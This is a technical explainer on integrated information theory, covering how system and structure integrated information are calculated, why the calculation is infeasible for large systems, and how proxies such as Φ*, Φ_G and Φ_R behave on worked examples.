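# Computable proxies for integrated information in neural networks and other machines

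## What integrated information is and why it cannot be computed for large systems

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. It starts from experience itself, whereas most scientific theories of consciousness start from the brain and look for the activity that accompanies experience. Tononi and his colleagues list properties that they believe every possible experience has, then work out what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. They conclude that an experience is identical to a certain kind of causal structure, in which the parts of a system act on one another in a way that the system could not reproduce if it were divided into separate parts.

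Integrated information theory defines two quantities. System integrated information (φ_s) determines which systems are candidates for consciousness, and structure integrated information (Φ) measures the amount of consciousness. Anyone who knew exactly how a system works could in principle compute both. In practice, the calculation is feasible only for a handful of units, which rules out brains and any artificial neural network of practical size. For these systems, researchers instead compute proxies, such as a statistic of recorded activity or a measure of how strongly a network responds to small changes. How good a proxy is depends first on the quantity it replaces.

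*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version of the theory. It holds that every experience exists, is for the one who has it, is specific, is unified, has definite borders and has an inner structure. Each property corresponds to a physical requirement, defined in terms of cause-effect power, which is the capacity to affect something and be affected. A conscious system must have this power over itself, and must have it as a whole. *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a digital camera, which does not meet this requirement. Its light sensors give a viewer plenty of information, but they do not act on one another, so the camera as a whole has an integrated information of zero.

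A system's φ_s cannot be determined from its behaviour alone. A feed-forward network, in which influence runs one way only, can reproduce any input-output function of a recurrent network (one with loops), but its φ_s is exactly zero. Integrated information theory is controversial, but the calculation of φ_s does not depend on whether the theory is true.

### What goes into the calculation

The calculation takes a set of units, their current state, and a table of transition probabilities. Two units that can each be on or off have four joint states, so their table has four rows, and each row gives the probability of every possible next joint state. The published formalism assumes that time runs in discrete steps, that the number of states is finite, and that each unit's next state is independent of the others' next states given the current joint state.

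A recording of the system is usually not enough to fill in this table. Each entry describes what would happen if the system were put into a given state, including states it never enters on its own. If two units always switch on and off together, no recording, however long, will show what follows when the first is on and the second is off. To fill in that row, an experimenter has to put the units into that state and observe what follows.

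The calculation also needs a baseline, because it measures how much the present state raises the probability of another state above chance. IIT computes chance by averaging over all possible states with equal weight, even if the system visits some far more often than others. Albantakis and colleagues justify equal weighting on the grounds that the quantity must describe the system from its own perspective. Barrett and Mediano (2019) criticize the formalism in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, but they agree that any other weighting would depend on information that an observer happens to hold. The choice matters a good deal for the proxies, because most of those that researchers apply to recordings instead use the observed distribution, meaning the frequencies with which the system visits its states when left to run.

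### The calculation of φ_s

The first step is to find the effect that the present state specifies most strongly. For the present state s and each possible next state e, compute

p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

where p(e | s) is the probability that e follows s, and p(e) is the chance level just described. The logarithm measures how far s raises the probability of e. The factor in front, which the theory calls selectivity, penalises a system whose influence spreads over many outcomes. The state with the highest product is the effect state, and the product itself is the intrinsic effect information. Its unit is the ibit, a bit weighted by a probability.

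A system of three on-off units illustrates the penalty. It has eight states, and we assume each has a chance level of 1/8. If the present state leads to one next state with certainty, the product is 1 × log₂ 8, or 3 ibits. If it leads to either of two states with equal probability, the product for each is 0.5 × log₂ 4, or 1 ibit, so this noise reduces the value by two thirds.

The cause side works the same way, except for the factor in front of the logarithm. The logarithm measures how much a possible previous state raises the probability of the present one. The factor in front is the probability that the system came from that previous state, given its present state. Bayes' rule gives this probability, assuming all previous states were equally likely.

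A cut, or partition, divides the units into two or more parts and severs each part's inputs, outputs, or both. Severing a connection means replacing it with noise, so that the receiving unit responds as if the sender were equally likely to be in each of its states. Cuts have a direction because, in IIT, a unit that only sends or only receives does not count as part of the whole. If some part of a system cannot both influence the rest and be influenced by it, there is a cut that changes nothing, and φ_s is zero.

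The loss from a cut on the effect side is

p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p_cut(e | s) ]

where e is now the effect state already found and p_cut is its probability after the cut. A negative result counts as zero. The cause side has a matching formula, and the smaller of the two losses is the loss for that cut.

To choose among the cuts, the formalism divides each cut's loss by the largest loss that cut could produce in any system of the same size. The cut with the smallest result is the minimum partition. Without this division, the comparison would favor cuts that separate a single unit, which tend to do little damage because they sever few connections, even if the system's real weak point runs through its middle. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) proved in *System Integrated Information* that the largest possible loss equals the number of possible connections the cut severs, counting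 every pair of sender and receiver whether or not they are actually connected. The reported φ_s is the raw loss across the minimum partition, before the division. If cuts tie, the one with the larger raw loss is chosen.

The procedure therefore selects a cut using one number and reports a different number as φ_s, so φ_s can jump when a tiny change in the system alters which cut is selected.

A system is a candidate for consciousness only if its φ_s exceeds that of every other set of units that overlaps with it, so φ_s must be computed for those sets too. Such a system is called a complex, and the sets that overlap with it are ruled out as candidates, however high their own φ_s.

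### A worked example with four units

Marshall and colleagues compute φ_s for a ring of four units, A to D, each with the value +1 (on) or −1 (off). Every unit receives a connection of weight 0.4 from the neighbour before it, 0.3 from the neighbour after it, 0.2 from itself and 0.1 from the unit opposite. A unit is on at the next step with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3x)), where x is the weighted sum of its inputs. All four units are currently off. The paper gives the final value, and the intermediate values below follow from its weights and equations.

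When all four units are off, x is −1 for each, and each stays off with probability 0.9526. All four stay off with probability 0.9526⁴, or 0.8234. The average probability of "all off" over the 16 possible starting states is 0.1676. The present state raises this almost fivefold, so "all off" is the effect state. It is also the cause state, but its backward probability is only 0.3071 because several other states could have led to the present one. The intrinsic effect information is 0.8234 × log₂ (0.8234 / 0.1676), or 1.89 ibits. The intrinsic cause information is 0.3071 times the same logarithm, or 0.71 ibits.

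Cutting {A, B} away from {C, D} in both directions replaces A's inputs from C and D with noise, which lowers its probability of staying off from 0.953 to 0.754. B's probability after the cut is 0.821, and by symmetry, C and D have the same two probabilities. The product of all four is 0.3829. The loss is 0.8234 × log₂ (0.8234 / 0.3829), or 0.910, on the effect side and 0.3071 times the same logarithm, or 0.339, on the cause side, and only the smaller loss counts.

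A few of the other cuts, with the cause-side loss, which is always the smaller one in this network:

| Cut | Connections severed | Raw loss (ibits) | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} from {C, D}, both directions | 8 | 0.339 | 0.0424 |
| {A, B} to {C, D}, one direction | 4 | 0.170 | 0.0424 |
| Outputs of A only | 3 | 0.131 | 0.0437 |
| Inputs of A only | 3 | 0.205 | 0.0682 |
| All four units apart | 12 | 0.818 | 0.0682 |
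| {A, C} from {B, D}, both directions | 8 | 0.679 | 0.0848 |

Cutting the outputs of A causes the smallest raw loss, 0.131, but it is not the minimum partition because its loss per connection, over three connections, is slightly greater than 0.0424. The one-way and two-way cuts between {A, B} and {C, D} tie at 0.0424 per connection, and the one with the larger raw loss is chosen. φ_s is therefore 0.3393 to four decimals, as Marshall and colleagues report. By symmetry, the cut between {A, D} and {B, C} gives the same value.

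With the same weights, the equations of Albantakis and colleagues also give 0.3393. The two papers treat units outside the system differently on the cause side, but there are none here. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its account of the calculation follows the reference software PyPhi and includes one more rule, that φ_s may not exceed the intrinsic information. This cap has no effect here because φ_s is 0.339 and the intrinsic information is 0.71.

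The ring has no weak point. When Marshall and colleagues rearranged the weights into two strongly coupled pairs with weak links between them, φ_s fell to 0.1477. When they coupled three units strongly and left the fourth loosely attached, it fell to 0.0628. As a share of the intrinsic information, φ_s fell from 48 per cent in the ring to 21 per cent in the first rearrangement and 10 per cent in the second. All three networks have four units with the same response curve, and they differ only in how the weights are arranged.

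### From φ_s to Φ

φ_s concerns the system as a whole. Φ concerns everything inside it. Once a complex is known, the calculation goes through all its subsets, single units, pairs, triples and so on up to the full set. For each it looks for the group of units over which the subset has its most irreducible cause, and likewise for its effect. A subset that has both, in agreement with the cause and effect states of the whole, contributes a distinction, with its own value of integrated information. Distinctions whose causes or effects overlap on the same units in the same states form relations, and these have values too. Φ is the sum of all the values. Each value depends on a cut of its own, but no final cut applies to the sum.

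Systems with the same φ_s can have very different values of Φ. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small machines that do the same job, such as counting eight coins at a tollbooth and opening the gate. Each has three on-off units and steps through its eight states in an equivalent cycle. The first two both have a φ_s of 2 ibits, but their Φ values are 21.01 and 3.64. The third has a φ_s of zero because one of its units sends signals to the other two but receives none from them, and it divides into three separate complexes.

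The gap between φ_s and Φ is wider in larger examples. A one-way ring of six units, each copying its predecessor with some noise, has a fairly high φ_s of 1.74 ibits but a Φ of only 7.65, because no group of units does anything together that the single units do not do alone. A more varied lattice of six units has 27 distinctions, over 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452. Even a proxy that tracked φ_s perfectly would therefore be a poor measure of Φ. If a paper reports "a proxy for integrated information" without specifying which of the two it means, readers cannot tell how wrong the proxy could be.

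### Where the cost comes from

The number of joint states doubles with each added on-off unit, so twenty units have 1,048,576. The table for twenty units would be manageable on its own, since the independence assumption allows one probability per unit and state, or about 21 million numbers. But a layer of 100 units has about 10³⁰ states, and somebody would have to set the layer to each of them.

The number of possible cuts also grows with the size of the system. There are 524,287 ways to split 20 units in two. Cuts into three or more parts also count, which raises the number of divisions to about 52 trillion, not including the choice of which inputs and outputs to sever. Accounting for direction adds many more cuts even in tiny systems. Four units can be divided into two or more parts in 14 ways and five units in 51, but He and colleagues count 150 directed cuts for four units and 1,061 for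 five.

These steps cover only one candidate system. To find out whether it is a complex, we must repeat the search for every subset that could overlap with it. Marshall and colleagues did this for a universe of eight units, which has 255 subsets, and found three complexes. They were a single unit with a strong connection to itself (φ_s = 0.49), a cluster of five (0.12) and a noisy pair (0.06). Many other sets had a positive φ_s but were excluded because they overlapped with one of these. Every subset has to be tested because the complexes would be hard to guess from the wiring diagram.

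Φ takes even more computation. Each subset of units may specify a distinction, so the calculation must pair each subset with every group of units that could be its cause or effect, and evaluate the cuts for each pairing. For 20 units, that makes about a trillion pairings for causes and another trillion for effects. The number of relations grows even faster, as the last column shows.

| On-off units | Joint states | Two-way splits | Subsets to test | Upper limit on relations |
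|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 15 | 32,767 |
| 8 | 256 | 127 | 255 | about 6 × 10⁷⁶ |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,287 | 1,048,575 | a number of 315,653 digits |

The relations in the last column don't have to be listed one by one, because Albantakis and colleagues have formulas for their number and summed value. There is no such shortcut for the distinctions. Strictly speaking, the whole procedure should also be repeated for every grain, that is, for every choice of what counts as a unit, a state and a time step.

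Computing time grows faster than exponentially with the number of units, as Barrett and Mediano note. Albantakis and colleagues put the practical limit of a full analysis at "idealized systems of a few units", and their own examples of Φ have at most six. Marshall and colleagues analyze an eight-unit universe but compute only φ_s for it. Faster computers will not raise this limit much, because in the first columns of the table doubling a machine's speed adds roughly one unit at best.

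### The four versions of the theory

Many of the proxies are older than the formulas above and were designed to approximate earlier definitions. Two standard quantities from information theory help distinguish these definitions. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero for two independent coins and one bit for two fair coins that always land the same way. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the average, weighted by the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and swapping the distributions generally changes it.

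In the 2004 version, Tononi used mutual information. He imagined splitting a system in two, filling one part with noise and measuring how much of it reached the other, then doing the same in reverse. He looked for the split that let the least noise through. This gave one number for the system, regardless of its state. In 2008, David Balduzzi and Tononi introduced a measure for a system in a particular state, in what became IIT 2.0. It used Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare what can be inferred about the whole system's past from its current state with what can be inferred about each part's past from that part's current state.

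*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced IIT 3.0, which applied the theory's requirements to single mechanisms inside a system as well as to the system itself. This version measured effects as well as causes and used the smaller of the two values as the final one. It also changed the distance measure again, to the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another if probability is moved like soil.

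The 2023 version replaced that distance with the product of selectivity and logarithm described above. On the effect side, this product is the largest single term of the Kullback-Leibler average, rather than the whole sum. In the three-unit case with two equally likely next states, Kullback-Leibler divergence from chance would be 2 bits, while the new measure gives 1 ibit. IIT 4.0 also added relations to the calculation, and with them changed what Φ means. Φ was a minimum over cuts in 2014, but in the 2023 version it is a sum without a cut of its own, and φ_s measures how far the whole resists division. The "Φ" that papers from before 2023 compare with a proxy is therefore closer in role to today's φ_s, though its formula is different.

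This affects much of the evidence about proxies. For example, Adam Barrett and Anil Seth published their practical measures for time series in 2011, when IIT 2.0 was current. Even if such a measure closely matched integrated information as defined in 2008, a separate argument would be needed to show that it also matches φ_s.

### Proxies, approximations and bounds

Measures of recorded activity mostly use mutual information and related quantities. Another family of measures starts from the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a network changes when each input changes very slightly, with the network in a given state. Obtaining the Jacobian takes little computation for artificial networks, even fairly large ones, because their equations are known.

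The Jacobian is also local, meaning that it describes sensitivities around a single state. Suppose the inputs in the ring of four units could vary smoothly instead of being on or off. With every unit off, the sensitivity along the strongest connection is 0.054, because a unit that is nearly certain to stay off barely reacts to a small change in its input. With the inputs in balance, so that x is zero, the sensitivity along the same connection is 0.30. The calculation of φ_s also concerns one present state, but its noise and chance levels draw on all the other states equally, including those far from the present one.

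Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, a preprint without peer review, object to calling computable measures "approximations" to Φ in work on brain data. They argue that one quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and there is a known limit on how far apart they can be. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, because physicists can calculate the largest error it will make. Gross domestic product is an informative and practical proxy for a country's standard of living, but no formula connects the two, so nobody can say how far off it is in a given case.

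In this usage, resembling the exact calculation is not enough to make a method an approximation. Albantakis and colleagues mention that considering only some of the cuts saves much of the work, as in a shortcut they call the "cut one" approximation. In the ring of four units, a search that tried only cuts around a single unit would select the cut through that unit's outputs and report 0.131. The exact value is 0.339, and there is no way to tell from the shorter search that its result is different.

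A bound is a value that the exact quantity provably cannot exceed, or cannot fall below. It is weaker than an approximation and often easier to get. φ_s is the loss from the minimum partition, which is the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection. Another cut can have a smaller total loss, as the 0.131 shows, so the loss from an arbitrary cut is not always an upper bound on φ_s. But no cut of four units severs more than 12 connections, so φ_s cannot exceed 12 times the loss per severed connection of any cut. For the outputs of A, this gives a bound of 12 × 0.0437, or about 0.52, from a single cut instead of 150. The bound is loose, and since a cut of n units can sever up to n(n − 1) connections, the multiplier rises from 12 to 380 for 20 units. Computing the bound also requires the system's transition probabilities under intervention, which nobody has for a brain.

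## The case for measuring integration in recorded activity

The practical measures that Barrett and Seth published in 2011 use a recording, such as the voltages at a set of electrodes, instead of transition probabilities under intervention. They compare how well the whole system's past predicts its present with how well each part's past predicts that part's present. Other researchers have since corrected these measures or replaced them with related ones.

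Measures of integration can be useful even if IIT is false. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, points out that few people dispute that a conscious system must be integrated in some sense, and that the controversial claim is that integration is enough. A researcher who rejects that claim could still use a sound measure of integration to compare sleep with waking, or one network with another. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, set consciousness aside and treat the measures as gauges of dynamical complexity, in which a system's parts behave differently from one another but the system still behaves as a whole. On this view, which some researchers call weak IIT, a measure can be useful even if it does not equal Φ.

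### From interventions to observations

Barrett and Seth kept IIT 2.0's comparison between whole and parts but replaced its equal weighting of past states with the observed distribution.

Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, give two reasons for using recorded activity instead of weighting all states equally. Equal weighting doesn't work for continuous quantities such as voltage, because no probability distribution gives equal weight to every real number. And no one can realistically fill in the full transition table for a brain. Tegmark adds that equal weighting describes a condition no brain is ever in, because a typical neuron would be firing about half the time, far more than in an epileptic seizure.

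A transition table for 100 on-off units has about 10³⁰ rows. For 100 continuous signals, if the joint distribution is Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) and stationary (its statistics do not change over time), the measures need only 5,050 variances and covariances within one moment and 10,000 covariances between one moment and the next. All of these can be estimated from an ordinary recording.

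A researcher who uses recorded activity no longer measures the system's mechanism. Equal weights make the calculation cover everything that could have led to the present state, while observed weights make it cover what usually did. Mediano, Seth and Barrett therefore describe the new measures as measures of dynamics and warn against treating them as generalisations or approximations of Φ in IIT 2.0 or 3.0. The measures also average over all the states a system visits, whereas φ_s is defined for a single present state. Stationarity is also hard to secure in practice, because the statistics of a long recording may drift, while a short one may miss states the system would have reached later.

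### One formula becomes two

Write X₀ and X₁ for the past and present of the whole system, and M₀ and M₁ for those of a part. I is mutual information. H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Averaged over present states, the IIT 2.0 measure for a given cut has two equivalent forms:

I(X₀; X₁) − Σ I(M₀; M₁)

Σ H(M₀ | M₁) − H(X₀ | X₁)

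The sums run over the parts. The first form is the information lost by treating the parts separately, and the second is the uncertainty gained. If all past states are equally likely, the parts' pasts are independent, so their entropies add up to the entropy of the whole and the two forms are equal.

In a recording, the parts are usually correlated, so the two forms give different values. For stationary data with two parts, the second exceeds the first by exactly the mutual information between the parts at a single moment. Mediano, Seth and Barrett note that either form can equally be considered the successor of the 2008 measure.

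The first form is whole-minus-sum φ, or φ_E, where the E stands for "empirical". For Gaussian data, each term has a closed formula:

I(X₀; X₁) = ½ log₂ [ det Σ(X₁) / det Σ(X₁ | X₀) ]

Here Σ(X₁) is the covariance matrix of the signals, and Σ(X₁ | X₀) is the covariance matrix of the errors left after the best linear prediction from the past. The determinant (det) measures the volume that the cloud of data points fills, so the formula compares the spread of the signals with the spread of the prediction errors. The same formula can be applied to non-Gaussian data, which gives the autoregressive form, φ_AR. This measure equals φ_E for Gaussian data and otherwise captures only linear prediction.

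Antonopoulos, Fokas and Bountis (2015), in *Dynamical Complexity in the C.elegans Neural Network*, simulated 277 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, sorted them into six communities, averaged the activity within each, and computed φ_AR on the six resulting signals. For the simulated membrane potential, φ_AR reached about 0.3 to 0.4 when connections were strong within communities and weak between them. For an ion current in the same simulated neurons, it reached only about 0.09, when connections between communities were strong. Which coupling looks most integrated therefore depends on which variable the researcher records. The authors suggest interpreting higher values as higher levels of consciousness, if φ_AR has a physical meaning at all, but the simulation does not test that interpretation.

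The second form is stochastic interaction, which Nihat Ay had introduced earlier in work unrelated to IIT. Unlike whole-minus-sum φ, it cannot be negative.

### Two units with shared noise

Oizumi, Amari and colleagues use a system of two units to show the flaws in both forms. At each step, each unit's new value is 0.4 × (x₁ + x₂) plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are the two units' current values. In matrix form, this is x(t+1) = A x(t) + noise, with every entry of A equal to 0.4. The noise in each unit has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two units' noise is c. One can think of c as the strength of a common outside source that disturbs both units.

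Both units receive the same input from the past, so their difference at the next step is only noise. Their sum does depend on the past, and it keeps 0.8 of its value from one step to the next. In the long run, the variance of the sum is 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or 1 / 0.36, times the variance of the noise that enters it. The whole system's past therefore gives ½ log₂ (1 / 0.36), or 0.737 bits, of information about its present, whatever the value of c.

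The parts do depend on c. The correlation between one unit's successive values is

r = 0.8 (1 + c) / (1.36 + 0.64 c)

and the information in that unit alone is −½ log₂ (1 − r²). With c = 0, r is 0.588 and each unit has 0.306 bits. Whole-minus-sum φ is 0.737 − 2 × 0.306, or +0.12 bits. With c = 0.9, r is 0.785, each unit has 0.691 bits, and φ falls to −0.65 bits. It crosses zero at a noise correlation of about 0.15. The coupling is 0.4 throughout.

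A negative amount of integration is hard to interpret. It arises because shared noise makes the two units nearly copies of each other. Each unit's past then contains almost all the predictive information about the system, and the formula subtracts this shared information twice.

Stochastic interaction has the opposite fault. It rises from 0.30 bits at c = 0 to 1.24 bits at c = 0.9, which is more than the 0.737 bits that the whole system carries from past to present. If A is set to zero, the units have no connections and the past carries no information about the present, yet stochastic interaction is still 1.20 bits at c = 0.9. Nearly all of the 1.24 bits therefore comes from the noise. Tegmark considers it debatable whether shared noise should count. No information flows between the two units, but the same information flows into both and links them.

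Oizumi, Amari and colleagues require a measure of integrated information to lie between zero and the information in the whole system, because it is supposed to be the portion of that information that the separate parts do not supply. Whole-minus-sum φ can fall below zero, and stochastic interaction can exceed the information in the whole system.

### Φ*: decoding with the wrong model

Their replacement, Φ*, keeps the first term of whole-minus-sum φ and changes what is subtracted. Suppose that someone tries to infer the system's past from its present. With the true probabilities p(X₁ | X₀), this decoder can extract all of the mutual information. A mismatched decoder uses a false model instead, in which each part evolves on its own:

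q(X₁ | X₀) = Π p(M₁ | M₀)

The product runs over the parts. The information that this decoder can still extract is I*, and

Φ* = I(X₀; X₁) − I*(X₀; X₁)

A decoder using a wrong model can never extract more information than one using the right model, and it can always extract zero by ignoring the data, so Φ* stays within both limits. When past states are weighted equally, Φ* reduces to the IIT 2.0 measure, so Oizumi, Amari and colleagues regard it as the natural extension of that measure to recordings.

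Φ* avoids subtracting the same content twice by letting the decoder raise the probabilities from its false model to a power β, chosen to extract as much information as possible. If the two units are perfect copies, the false model multiplies the same evidence by itself, as if it came from two independent sources. Setting β to ½ corrects this by taking the square root, so ignoring the link between the units loses no information and Φ* is zero. In the two-unit system at c = 0.9, the best β is about 0.55 and Φ* is 0.002 bits. At c = 0, the best β is 0.88 and Φ* is 0.21 bits.

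Φ* is easy to compute for Gaussian data, although the formula in the original paper was wrong. Mediano, Seth and Barrett derived the correct formula and found that it reproduced the original simulations. When they wrote, there was no known way to compute Φ* for non-Gaussian continuous data.

### Φ_G: distance to the nearest disconnected system

Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, approach the matter differently. They consider every possible system in which each part's present depends only on that part's own past, and look for the one closest to the real system. Φ_G is the remaining distance, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

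Φ_G = min over q of D(p ‖ q), subject to q(M₁ | X₀) = q(M₁ | M₀) for every part

Φ_G is the smallest distance between the actual system and any model in which the connections between parts have been cut. One such model makes the present entirely independent of the past. Its distance from the actual system equals the mutual information between the whole system's past and present, so Φ_G cannot exceed that amount. Stochastic interaction can exceed it, which is that measure's main fault. It also compares the system with a disconnected model, but that model must remove the noise the parts share as well as the connections between them. Φ_G removes only the connections and lets the parts stay correlated for other reasons.

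The method also improves on adding up the influences between pairs of units. Suppose two on-off units will both be on at the next step if exactly one of them is on now, and both off otherwise, with all four starting states equally likely. Given the current state of either unit, the current state of the other provides one bit of information about the next step. Adding the two influences gives two bits, but the system carries only one bit from one step to the next.

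For Gaussian data, Φ_G is ½ log₂ of the ratio of the prediction-error covariance determinant in the nearest disconnected system to that in the real one. Finding the nearest system generally requires a numerical search. In the two-unit example, symmetry reduces this to a search for one number, the weight each unit gives its own past once the connections between the units are cut. The best weight is 0.624, higher than the original 0.4 because each unit's own past also carries some of the information its neighbour used to supply. Φ_G is then 0.297 bits for every value of c.

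In *Geometry of Information Integration* (2017), Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi compare four ways of disconnecting a system and prefer Φ_G because it isolates the causal influence between parts. Here, as in the 2015 paper, "causal" refers to influence inferred statistically from observation, which need not be physical causation. An unrecorded part of the system could account entirely for an apparent influence between two recorded parts.

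### Φ_R: restoring what was subtracted twice

A third repair keeps whole-minus-sum φ and corrects its arithmetic. It comes from integrated information decomposition, which *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) sets out in full. Information can be held by both of two units (redundant), only the first, only the second, or only the two together (synergistic). Information held in one of these four ways in the past can be held in any of the four in the present, which makes 16 combinations, called atoms.

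The information in the whole system is the sum of all 16 atoms. The information that the first unit's past gives about its own present is the sum of four of them, because at each time it must be either redundant or unique to that unit. The same goes for the second unit. The two sets of four share one atom, which is redundant in both the past and the present, so together they contain seven different atoms. Subtracting both units' information from the whole therefore leaves nine atoms with a plus sign and the shared atom, which was subtracted twice, with a minus sign. φ is negative when the shared atom is larger than the sum of those nine.

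The remedy is to add the atom back:

Φ_R = φ + (information redundant in both past and present)

The first version of the decomposition paper, *Beyond integrated information* (2019), proposed this correction, and *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) defined the corrected quantity as a measure in its own right. The corrected measure contains two atoms for information that moves from one unit to the other and seven that involve synergy.

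The correction requires a value for the redundancy, but information theory gives only 15 equations for the 16 atoms. A definition of redundancy has to supply the last equation, and researchers have not agreed on one. A common choice for Gaussian data is minimum mutual information, which here means the smallest amount of information that either unit's past gives about either unit's present. In the two-unit system, all four of these amounts are equal, so the redundancy is the information one unit's past gives about its own present, which is 0.306 bits at c = 0 and 0.691 bits at c = 0.9. Φ_R is then 0.43 and 0.05 bits, respectively. With this definition and this symmetry, Φ_R is the information the pair's past gives about its present beyond what one unit's past gives about its own.

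Three small examples from Mediano, Rosas and colleagues show how much a single number can leave out. Each system has two on-off units whose initial states are fair coin flips. The units then update as follows.

- The second unit copies the first, which is then set at random.
- The first unit switches on if exactly one of the two was on, and the second is then set at random.
- Both next states are random, except that the number of units that are on stays odd if it was odd and even if it was even.

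Whole-minus-sum φ is exactly 1 bit for all three systems. There is no redundancy to add back, so Φ_R is also 1 bit. But each system has only one non-zero atom, and that atom is different in each: transfer from the first unit to the second, synergy that becomes unique to the first unit, and synergy that stays synergy.

IIT 4.0 would treat these systems very differently. In the first two, nothing acts on one of the units, so φ_s is zero. The published formalism does not cover the third, because the next states of its two units are not independent given the current state. Defenders of the decomposition could reply that it distinguishes the three cases, while a single value of φ_s would not. This is a good argument for reporting the atoms, but a weaker one for reporting Φ_R, which adds nine of them back together.

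### What the repairs disagree about

The values for the two-unit system, calculated from the definitions above, are as follows.

| Quantity, in bits | c = 0 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the whole system | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Sum over the two units | 0.613 | 1.382 |
| Whole-minus-sum φ | 0.124 | −0.645 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.305 | 1.243 |
| Φ* | 0.212 | 0.002 |
| Φ_G | 0.297 | 0.297 |
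| Φ_R | 0.431 | 0.046 |

Φ*, Φ_G and Φ_R all stay between zero and 0.737 here, but as the noise correlation rises, two of them fall almost to zero and the third stays the same. The measures quantify different things, so I would not call any of these results an error. If integration means how strongly the units drive each other, it should stay constant, since the coupling does. But it should fall if it means how much the whole predicts that the parts cannot, because the units become near-copies of each other and the whole then predicts little more than the parts do.

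The exact theory cannot resolve this question, because IIT 4.0 does not allow infinitely many states or shared noise. This system has infinitely many possible states, and it also has shared noise unless c is zero. Someone who finds that Φ* falls during anaesthesia would therefore have to check whether the coupling between brain regions had weakened or the regions had only begun to receive more common input.

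The repaired measures are also not entirely new. In *Unifying Pairwise Interactions in Complex Dynamics*, Cliff, Bryant and colleagues (2022) applied 237 statistics to pairs of signals from 1,053 datasets, including heartbeats, earthquakes, share prices and simulated systems. When they grouped the statistics by how similarly they ranked the pairs, Φ*, Φ_G and stochastic interaction fell into the same group as 16 versions of Granger causality. Granger causality, which an economist introduced in 1969, measures how much one series helps to predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. The average similarity within the group was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. So for pairs of signals, older methods could already detect much of what these measures detect. The comparison does not cover larger systems, where measuring integration involves searching for the weakest cut.

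### Tegmark's taxonomy

Tegmark wanted to know how many reasonable measures of integration there are. He starts from the idea that a system without integration is two machines running side by side. His method is to find two separate machines that imitate the real system and measure how poorly they do it. This method requires several choices.

The first is how to build the two machines, for which he lists five methods, or factorisations. One method, used in IIT, feeds each part random input in place of the other part, with all of the other part's states equally likely. Another draws the random input from the observed distribution instead. The other three use the best possible imitation when the present state is unknown, when it is known, or on average over present states.

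The next choice is which probability distributions to compare. They can describe the present and future together, the future of the whole, the future of one part, or the past of one part. In each case, the present state can be unknown, known only as separate probabilities for the two parts, or fully known. This gives 12 pairs of distributions, each with one real and one imitated. The last choice is among seven ways to measure the distance between the two distributions, including Kullback-Leibler divergence, the earth mover's distance of IIT 3.0 and the mismatched decoding behind Φ*.

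The choices combine to give 420 measures, but most are undefined, always zero or identical to others. The best imitation on average is the same as the best one without knowing the state. The best imitation given the present state produces a measure that is zero for every deterministic system, however tightly connected. Tegmark uses Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance for all but a few of the remaining measures, which leaves 21 to examine.

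He then applies his requirements: a measure should never be negative, stay finite for large systems, be zero when the parts do not interact, have a clear interpretation and be practical to compute. Whole-minus-sum φ fails because it can be negative. For example, if two bits never change, do not interact and happen to be equal, each bit's state gives one bit of information about its own future, but the pair's state also gives only one bit in total, so φ is 1 − 2 = −1.

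Tegmark keeps seven measures. One is Φ*, another is equivalent to stochastic interaction when the data are stationary, and a third is a version of the second for a known present state. A fourth is the measure of IIT 3.0, which he considers attractive in principle for very small systems but impractical for others.

The remaining three measures are Tegmark's own, and they address a fault that the other proxies share. According to IIT, one-way influence contributes no integration, yet whole-minus-sum φ, stochastic interaction and Φ* can all be positive for it. An example is the influence of light-sensitive cells in the eye on the brain, if we assume for simplicity that the brain does not affect them. Tegmark computes how much the rest of the system adds to predicting one part's future, then how much it adds to reconstructing that part's past, and takes the smaller number. The result is zero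 for one-way influence in either direction. Two of the three measures also work for continuous signals, and all three refer to a particular present state, as φ_s does. Of the measures for recordings, these are closest to IIT in construction, though two of them still take their probabilities from observation.

Tegmark's taxonomy rules out many measures but does not single out one, and how much it settles depends on whether one accepts his requirements. Stochastic interaction meets them but fails those of Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, who require, as Tegmark does not, that a measure stay below the information in the whole. Φ_G is not in the taxonomy because its nearest disconnected system may keep correlated noise and so is not a pair of separate machines.

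### Finding the weakest cut

All the formulas so far assume a given cut. To obtain a value for the system, a researcher has to find the minimum partition, and a poor choice of cut can give a badly misleading value. In one of Tegmark's examples, the first of four bits swaps values with the third at every step, and the second swaps with the fourth. Cutting between the first two bits and the last two severs every connection and gives a high value. But the system's integration is zero, because a cut that keeps each swapping pair together severs no connections.

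Using recordings removes the need for an enormous transition table, but still requires a search through every way to split the signals into two groups. A computer can do this for 20 signals, but not for 100, which can be split in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways.

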